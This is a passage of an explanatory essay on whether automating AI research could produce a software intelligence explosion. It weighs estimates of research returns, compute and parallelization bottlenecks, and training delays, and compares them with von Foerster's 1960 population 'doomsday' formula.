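| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 4.8 months | 8.4 months | none |

The first two rows have the same r, but the asymptote is almost twice as far away in the second. The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, but the rate of acceleration depends on λ − β. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before in the first row, and 0.93 times as long in the second.

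More computing power doesn't affect whether growth accelerates, because C appears only in the constant, but it does make the asymptote arrive sooner. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a company that started with twice as many chips would reach the asymptote after 23 months instead of 35.

Even in the last row, software after five years is about 800 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 10,000 times if every doubling had taken 4.5 months.

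The distinction between the ratio and the difference affects a prominent forecast. Chan and colleagues used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which average the estimates for three fields of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

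But λ = 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio r is reliable even though the separate exponents are not. If r stays at 1.39 and λ falls to 1, the highest value the theory normally allows, the tenfold speedup takes 23 months instead of 17. It takes about three years with λ = 0.6 and about six with λ = 0.3. The estimates of r may therefore support acceleration without supporting the 17-month figure.

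### How researchers estimate r

Estimates of r come from software research done by people, because nobody can yet observe a fully automated loop. If software improved at a steady percentage rate while research effort also grew at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. In that case, r is the number of times software doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period.

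Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) includes a simple calculation of r. It pools one estimate of progress in running efficiency with three of progress in training efficiency, which gives an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives r = 1.07. Using only the estimate for running efficiency, which better reflects how many artificial researchers the chips can run, would give r = 1.36.

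Other estimates count researchers or papers instead of a company's staff. Forethought relied mainly on work by Epoch AI, which covered several kinds of software. The table includes linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed constraints, and satisfiability solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true.

| Software | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
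| Chess programs | Epoch AI | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Epoch AI | 1.6 | – |
| Satisfiability solvers | Epoch AI | 3.5 | – |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |

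The ranges are 90% intervals for image recognition and for Ho and Whitfill's language model estimate, and 95% intervals for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate. Ho and Whitfill also studied reinforcement learning, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 2.7.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Several come from the same method, so an error in it would affect them all. The central estimate for chess is below 1, and chess has some of the best performance data because ratings provide a measurement for every year. But chess is also the least like modern AI research, so its estimate doesn't deserve much more weight than the others.

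### What the estimates leave out

Research effort is the hardest quantity to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning as the input to language models. But language models also benefit from research in other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past parts of a network, an idea that draws heavily on work in image recognition. Adding every paper on images would include a lot of irrelevant research, but leaving them all out would miss some that mattered.

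They also measured effort inside a single company. Each year from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency improved about threefold. If computing counts for two thirds of the research input and staff for one third, r is about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than company research. Including it would then lower the input's growth rate and raise r.

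Measurements of software progress are no better. For language models, there is an average growth rate but no reliable level for each year. The calculation therefore has to assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Many pairs of λ and β also fit a single average equally well, which is why Ho and Whitfill's method can produce a plausible r from an implausible λ.

Eth and Davidson filled the gaps with explicit guesses. Better tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r up to twofold. New abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, might double it again. These adjustments brought Forethought's best guess to between 1 and 4. Eth and Davidson then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for their experiments and an AI on fixed hardware would not. Together, these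 adjustments can change r by more than most of the published estimates differ from each other.

Ho and Whitfill correct more heavily for fixed computing power, which puts all of their own estimates below 1. Their correction depends on how far labour can replace experiments, which is a separate question from how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli tested how much the uncertainty matters by drawing 200,000 combinations of plausible values. In 56% of them, r was above 1. He also required AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and both conditions held in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He found that the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in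 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

On this evidence, r could easily be 0.7 or 1.5. Ho and Whitfill think further statistical analysis of the same data will add little, so they propose experiments. Researchers could train models on old and new data using the same algorithms, to measure how much progress comes from the data. They could also randomly assign teams different computing budgets and compare their discoveries, or test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The last experiment might need a training run that only a few companies can afford. One commenter on the article doubted that the proposals were feasible and preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks. That would help predict when AI can do all the research, but not how the pace would change afterwards.

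### How fast and how far

The calculations so far start from today's pace, but replacing human researchers with AI could itself speed up progress before the feedback loop adds anything. Chan and colleagues estimated how large the AI workforce might be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

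That estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power to run than today's models. Forethought points out that the first such AI might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though better software would soon reduce the computing power needed.

The effect of a larger workforce also depends on λ. If research labour rose a thousandfold overnight, progress under the equation would be 63 times as fast with λ = 0.6, but only 8 times as fast with λ = 0.3. Eth and Davidson guess that the doubling time might fall from about six months to one or two months. If it starts at one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6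 and 4.8 days. The examples for r = 0.7 and r = 3 assume λ = 1. A lower λ with the same r would make both the slowdown and the acceleration more gradual.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden turned such calculations into a forecast. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent rate, which came from both better software and more computing power, but in the forecast software alone would have to produce the gains.

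Their forecast assumes that an AI able to do all the research already exists. The result depends on how much that AI initially speeds up progress, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Tadepalli gives their central value of r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on image recognition. The forecast also assumes that r falls as software approaches its limits, so growth eventually slows even if it accelerates at first.

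Making three years of AI progress in one year doesn't require an explosion (r > 1). If automation made software progress eight times as fast, the pace then stayed constant, and software accounts for half of recent AI progress, one year would bring the equivalent of four ordinary years. Making ten years of progress in one would need a twentyfold speedup on the same assumption, either immediately or through later acceleration. The 60% figure is therefore partly a judgement about how much a huge workforce would help, while r matters more for the 20% figure.

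### When chips and the economy improve too

Holding hardware fixed makes the software loop easier to study, but companies will keep buying chips when AI takes over their research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software research as part of a network with other kinds of research. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

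A simplified version with only software and chips shows how the loops add up. Let the amount of AI labour be the efficiency of software multiplied by the performance of chips. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the research in each sector, so that a doubling of AI labour counts as f doublings of research effort there. Software then gains r × f doublings, and chips gain their own r × f. Since AI labour is the product of the two, the gains add, and growth accelerates if

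(r × f for software) + (r × f for chips) > 1.

The next table uses r = 0.9 for software, at which software progress alone would fizzle out, and r = 4 for chips, which is Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's rough estimate for chip technology.

| Software research done by AI | Chip research done by AI | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 0.9 | growth slows |
| 100% | 5% | 1.1 | growth accelerates |
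| 50% | 5% | 0.65 | growth slows |
| 50% | 15% | 1.05 | growth accelerates |

Even a small amount of automation in chip research matters because its returns have been high. The economic loop adds another term to the sum, which would rise by 0.1 if each doubling of AI labour brought in enough money to increase the stock of chips by a tenth of a doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a similar loop, in which higher output pays for computing power and data and may relieve shortages of both.

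In the full model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a singularity within six years. They found that tasks AI can't yet do don't change the result if automation advances fast enough.

The early date is probably due mostly to two parts of the set-up, one of which is the assumption that AI does all the software research. In the simplified version, halving that share lowers the sum by 0.45, more than twice what the 5% share of chip research adds. The six years begin only when AI does all the software research, which it does not yet do.

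The simulation also uses recent trends in AI progress, which are extremely fast by economic standards. Take a single loop with r = 1.1 and λ = 0.6. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the asymptote is ten years away. If it takes a year, the asymptote is 27 years away, and if it takes 23 years, as it might for a whole economy growing at 3% a year, the asymptote is more than 600 years away. Hanson made this objection about the constants in 1998, but AI software is already improving quickly, which is a much better answer than Yudkowsky had.

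The network also makes the exact value of r for software less important. If it were 0.9, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, but software and chips together still might. However, the sum in the table ignores the time it takes to build chip factories.

### Compared with the 1998 loop

The modern equations include both links in Yudkowsky's loop. He made intelligence depend on computing power and efficiency, and L = C × A makes research labour depend on the same two quantities. His other link, from intelligence back to efficiency, becomes the equation for dA/dt. The returns r are roughly his loop gain measured in doublings. Doubling software efficiency doubles research labour, and r indicates whether that is enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

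The main addition is β, which represents Hanson's objection that people make the easy improvements first. In his example of the self-improving engineer, λ is 1, and β is 1 if each 1% improvement takes 1% more work than the last and 2 if it takes 2% more. Economists have now estimated how λ compares with β for AI, but they disagree about which side of the threshold AI is on.

Yudkowsky also expected a differently shaped curve, with a bottleneck followed by a snap. With a constant r, the software equation gives growth that speeds up or slows down smoothly, and when r is close to 1 it takes a long time to tell which. His curve would require r to start below 1 and rise above it as software improves, perhaps because the AI comes to understand its own architecture. Forethought expects r to fall instead, because it must eventually drop to zero as software reaches its limits. In these models, any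 sudden change comes from AI taking over the research, not from a discovery that the AI makes later.

As Ord pointed out, these models track efficiency and not how intelligent each researcher is. Ho and Whitfill note that making researchers more intelligent might help far more than adding researchers, which would raise r. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. An r estimated from efficiency could therefore be too high or too low for the loop that Yudkowsky had in mind.

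## What could slow the software loop: experiments, parallel work, unautomated tasks and time

In the software equation, progress depends only on research labour and the difficulty of the remaining ideas. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, ways to divide the work, people to do what AI can't, and time to train each new model. A shortage of any of these could stop progress from accelerating even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

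### Experiments need computing power

Suppose a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments. The researchers might use the extra thinking time to design one experiment that answers a question that used to take ten, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of computing power halves relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much computing power per researcher. That is four times as much if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, because extra computing power is then of little use without more researchers.

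The next table shows how much research gets done when the computing power for experiments stays fixed and the number of researchers grows. Both inputs have equal weight, and each column starts at 1.

| Number of researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times as many | 266 | 32 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 million times as many | 250,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 2.0 |
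| Highest possible | no limit | no limit | 16 | 2 |

If σ is 1 or more, enough extra researchers can raise the total to any level. If σ is below 1, the fixed computing power sets a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a fully automated loop. If σ is above 1, growth explodes under the usual condition that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour supplies only part of the research effort, so r has to be higher (above 2 if the inputs have equal weight). If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible, so a σ below 1 nearly rules out an explosion from software alone.

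A σ below 1 doesn't rule out a large temporary acceleration, but the ceiling depends heavily on the exact value. In the table, the ceiling is twice the starting level when σ is 0.5 and 16 times when σ is 0.8. It would be 512 times if σ were 0.9.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between labour and computing from 2014 to 2024. They compared research computing per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

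A test on a small model may reveal little about a much larger one, so they tried a second version. It replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments each company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

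The two versions disagree because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive. Labour's share of spending fell over the same period. In the first version, companies seem to have replaced labour with computing power as it got cheaper, while in the second they seem to have kept paying for full-size experiments despite the rising cost because researchers couldn't replace them.

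Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right, and their data are weak. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this holds the number of full-size experiments constant throughout, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate by You (2025) that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. An error in the ratio does no harm if it is the same every year, but there is little reason to expect that.

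Their conclusion also depends on whether better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. In the first version it doesn't. In the second, the company uses the savings to make its frontier model more capable, so a full-size experiment still takes the same share of its chips. A company could instead stop making its largest model more capable for a while and run experiments at that level with less and less computing power. The numbers of experiments and researchers would then both increase as software improved, and a low σ would matter much less.

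Researchers may also learn to get more from small experiments. If a model a thousandth of the full size gives reliable results, a company can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one at full size. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain of this kind speeds up progress but doesn't change whether there is an explosion. To change that, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

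AI might also waste fewer experiments than people do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Favaro and Clark (2026), who compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems are sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Choosing experiments well is one way labour could replace computing power, but it doesn't remove the need to test the chosen ideas on models close to full size, where Whitfill and Wu's second version puts the bottleneck.

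### Research that can't all happen at once

The software equation already allows for some wasted effort, because λ can be below 1. But it assumes that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He imagines a team trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

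Trammell calls tools like the simulator "parallelization technology". The existing tools limit how much research effort can be useful at once, and this limit rises as the tools improve. The table adds such a limit to the software equation, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. It assumes there are already more artificial researchers than the limit allows.

| Rise in the ceiling each time software efficiency doubles | Tenth doubling of software | Asymptote |
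|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 months | after 35 months |
| 1.74-fold | 2.7 months | after 83 months |
| 1.59-fold | 4.5 months | none |
| 1.41-fold | 8.4 months | none |

Every row has r = 1.5, which meets the usual condition for an explosion. With a ceiling, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Any explosion can also come much later.

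A ceiling would also reduce the initial jump in speed. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but only 20 times as many could do useful work at once, progress would be six times as fast instead of 63.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. In many experiments, each step depends on earlier ones, so adding chips lets more experiments run in parallel but doesn't make any one of them finish sooner. And a million researchers need a million useful things to do, so they have to combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work.

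AI should be easier to coordinate than people. Copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share their code and experimental records. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the ceiling when AI takes over the research. But copies of a model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Still, he thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

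He doesn't estimate how fast the ceiling rises, and he thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the more important limit. His argument is therefore mainly a reason for wider error bars on any date calculated from r. It also concerns only the number of researchers. A better researcher may find a shorter sequence of steps, which would speed up progress without more parallel work.

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT faster to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar experiment by METR, which varied how much it spent on agents working on the NanoGPT problem. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors could continue at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.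 This suggests that spending more on the same agents soon brings little further progress. The experiment can't show whether the agents got in one another's way or had found everything they could, and its results come from a single run.

### Tasks that AI can't do

If agents run out of ideas that people can still find, people have to do part of the research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If people worked at their usual pace and AI did its share instantly, research would be twice as fast with AI doing half of it and ten times as fast with AI doing 90%.

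Amdahl's law assumes that every task is indispensable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli assumes that a lot of work on some tasks can partly make up for a lack of work on others, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. The table shows the maximum speed-up in each case if AI labour were unlimited and people concentrated on the unautomated tasks.

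| Share of tasks AI can do | Every task indispensable | Tadepalli's elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 130,000-fold |

AI never does all the research in Tadepalli's model, but progress can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks and software becomes more efficient, both quickly enough. Neither process can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, AI labour piles up on tasks AI can already do, while automating more tasks without improving efficiency means the same chips have to cover more and more work.

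Each process has its own version of r, which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates it at 3.45 for new abilities and 1.07 for efficiency, and new abilities are the slower of the two in only a fifth of his simulations. This suggests that slow progress in efficiency is more likely to stop the loop than unautomated tasks are. But the 95% interval for new abilities runs from 0.6 to 8.2, and the estimate depends on METR's time horizons being a good guide to which research tasks AI can take over.

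Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development on its own in August 2026, up from 1% in March (Favaro and Wright, 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Chan and colleagues describe this work as having "only high-level human supervision". Anthropic's own models did the rating. If they rated consistently, staff delegated much more to AI in August than in March, but the figures don't measure how much faster research became. Under Amdahl's law, doing 26% of the work instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be lower if staff delegated easy work, or projects they would otherwise have skipped. It could be higher because AI also helps people with the other 74%. METR later estimated that AI made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, which suggests that this help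 matters.

OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the company is short of chips, it probably finds the models useful, but these figures measure activity and spending rather than progress. People still choose and define the tasks, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can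 solve in hours or days.

OpenAI's leaders evidently take the acceleration seriously. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post at the same time calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

Other evidence comes from research that AI has produced. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. An automated system also came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that discovered better algorithms, which cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%.

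AlphaEvolve's result comes closest to what the loop needs: new methods that improve the next AI. But it dates from 2025 and was small. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises tests by AI companies in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but solved few complex debugging problems. If AI's abilities remain this uneven, people might still be a bottleneck on a small but important part of the work.

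Even a reliable measure of how much faster people work would not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain of roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical and guesses that making labour five times as fast would be enough. If a given percentage increase in labour speed always raises the rate of progress by the same percentage, fourfold faster labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess, but only 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate. Much of this disagreement is presumably about σ again, because faster researchers who need the same experiments soon have to wait for them.

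### Waiting for a model to train

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose each new model takes three months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 3.3, so new models arrive 1.8 times as often. Even instant research would only double the pace. Researchers can keep working while a model trains, which might make the next model a bigger improvement, but they have to use the old model for that work.

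Chan and colleagues mention two possible workarounds, though they say it is unclear how far either can go. Developers can keep improving the same model after its main training, through further training or better tools. They can also use gains in training efficiency to shorten the run. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, a model that takes three months to train today would take about two weeks a year from now, but it would be no more capable. Any part of an efficiency gain used to shorten the run is not available to improve the model.

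The delay matters less for running efficiency, because some improvements that let the same chips run more copies of a model don't require a new training run. A loop that produces more AI researchers could therefore be faster than one that produces better ones.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates how much a delay limits the loop. If a small improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large one cycle later, the effect can't grow faster than 1.5-fold per cycle, however much research a company fits into each cycle. That is 2.25-fold a year if a cycle takes six months, about 5-fold if it takes three months and about 130-fold if it takes one month. A minimum cycle length would rule out a vertical asymptote, as Ord's theorem implies, but could still allow extremely fast growth.

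### Measuring the strength of the loop

It would be useful to know how strong the loop is before it becomes obvious. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a chain of three effects:

- how much a given increase in research effort improves software efficiency, which is r;
- how much better software raises AI capability;
- how much greater capability increases research effort.

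If the product of the three factors is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the choice of scale does not affect the product.

They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second effect, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They have almost no evidence for the third, so they calculate that it would have to be about 15% more research effort for each extra index point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

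Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI's contribution to productivity rose from nothing to the fourfold gain that staff reported, the increase was about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only 4% per point.

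The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the loop would already be just strong enough on the staff's figures. If a doubling of efficiency added only 2.6 index points, as Ho and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 implies, the threshold would be about 27%.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the current figure would be 17% per point, which is above their threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

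A loop that is strong enough now may also weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a hundred times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where changes are easy to test, so early acceleration may come disproportionately from those parts of AI development.

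Burtsev's measure is close to theirs. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. He counts only the feedback that makes it through the whole development process. If an AI suggests ten good ideas but the company has time to test and adopt only two, the other eight don't improve the next model.

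As with the loop gain, the dividing line for the reproduction number is 1. Burtsev argues that the speed of progress doesn't show whether the number is above 1. A company that doubles its research budget may improve its AI much faster, but in his model this speeds up the feedback and the growing difficulty equally, so the reproduction number stays the same. But with a reproduction number of 1.05, the effect of an improvement takes at least 14 cycles to double, or seven years if a cycle takes six months, which few people would notice.

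Index scores have risen faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024, likely for reasons other than AI doing research. AI probably did little of the research at the time, and Whitfill and Wu assume it did none before 2025.

Burtsev's simulations also show that even a weak loop can speed up progress. In one of them, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but AI passes an illustrative threshold for superintelligence in 74 years with feedback, compared with 96 without it. He chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different outcomes, so these times aren't forecasts.

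Measuring each company separately could miss part of the loop. Suppose two laboratories copy each other's ideas, and an improvement at either one leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Secrecy between companies would therefore weaken the loop, though Burtsev doesn't estimate how much companies learn from one another in practice.

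The companies hold most of the missing numbers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports that include how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but these would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If they expect little from either alone but a great deal from both, σ is probably low.

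## Extending a curve to a singularity: objections and replies

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Its curve has a vertical asymptote at Friday 13 November 2026, when the population would become infinite. The actual population that day was about 8.3 billion. Vienna hosted a "Doomsday Conference" on the same day, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* reports that AI was on the minds of many who attended.

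### A formula for world population

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population over the past two thousand years and fitted this curve:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The power is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Written as a growth equation, the formula has a growth exponent of 2.01. To explain the formula, von Foerster supposed that because people can communicate, a larger population would cooperate better and grow faster, whereas fruit flies in a bottle compete more as they multiply.

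The date seemed well established. The three calculated that their method, applied in Napoleon's time, would have predicted the same date to within 30 years, and they estimated the error in their own prediction at five and a half years. The table compares their formula with population milestones from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

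| Year | World population | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 37 billion |
| mid-2026 | 8.3 billion | 480 billion |

For decades the formula forecast population well. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay on it appeared in *Science* in October 2026, found that it was more accurate than the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Population fell below the curve only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

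The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. The formula required it to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1993. Population had run ahead of the formula by then, so the total took about 30 years to fall behind and show that the formula had failed.

In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains why von Foerster's forecast failed. Population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer children died, and once most children survived, further gains in survival could add little to growth. People also began to want fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the cut von Foerster had called for.

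Even without these changes, biology would have kept the population from following the curve. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains, so by May 2025 the formula required the population to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. As Ord argues about generation times, a process can't reach infinity on a fixed date if each round takes at least some minimum time.

Von Foerster knew most of this. The predicted date was his 115th birthday, and Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that he expected limits to take effect, and that critics who treat his paper as a failed forecast miss the joke. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years.

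Ediev thinks the curve may still have captured a real feedback loop, in which more people produce more knowledge, and the resulting technology keeps more people alive. The loop broke when greater wealth stopped leading to more people. Open Philanthropy points out that in the last century or so, people in most of the world have had fewer children as they became richer, while the economy has continued to grow. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). The US Census Bureau expects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

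In the software loop, the corresponding link is from better software to more research. It seems less likely to break in the same way, because a company that can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips only has to decide to do so. Other links could still break, such as the one from more researchers to more useful experiments.

### Three curves with the same start

Early data often can't show which kind of curve a process is following. The three curves below all start at 1 with the same slope, but the S-curve levels off at 3.

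| Year, t | Hyperbola, 1/(1 − t/10) | Exponential, e^(t/10) | S-curve, 3/(1 + 2e^(−0.15t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.54 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | no value | 7.4 | 2.7 |

After two years, the highest and lowest curves are only about 3% apart. Von Foerster's population estimates typically differed from his curve by 7%. With errors of that size, a single measurement could not distinguish the hyperbola from the exponential until after year 3, or the exponential from the S-curve until about year 5, when the hyperbola is halfway to its singularity.

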